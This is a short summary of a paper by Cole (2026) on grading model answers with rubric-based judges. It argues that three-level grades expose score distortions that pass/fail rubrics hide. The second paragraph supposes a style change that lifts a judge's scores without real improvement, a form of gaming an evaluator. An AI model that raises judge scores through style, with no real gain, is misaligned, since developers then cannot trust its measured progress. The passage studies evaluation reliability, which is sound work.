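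Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, recommends a third grade for criteria that an answer partly meets, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. If a rubric counts partial success as failure, a model earns no reward for it, and a developer can't see when the model goes from partial success to complete failure. Cole distorted a judge's scores on mathematics and science problems in 14 ways that left every pass-or-fail verdict unchanged, and all 14 distortions became visible with three grades.

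More grades do not expose every problem. If a change in style raises the judge's score on every criterion just as a real improvement would, even continuous scores cannot distinguish the two. Cole built an example in which two models had identical grades but their true accuracy was predicted to differ by 18 percentage points. Four searches through real model outputs found no natural example of such an exact match. Cole still advises developers to check gains against evidence from outside the judge, such as known correct answers.
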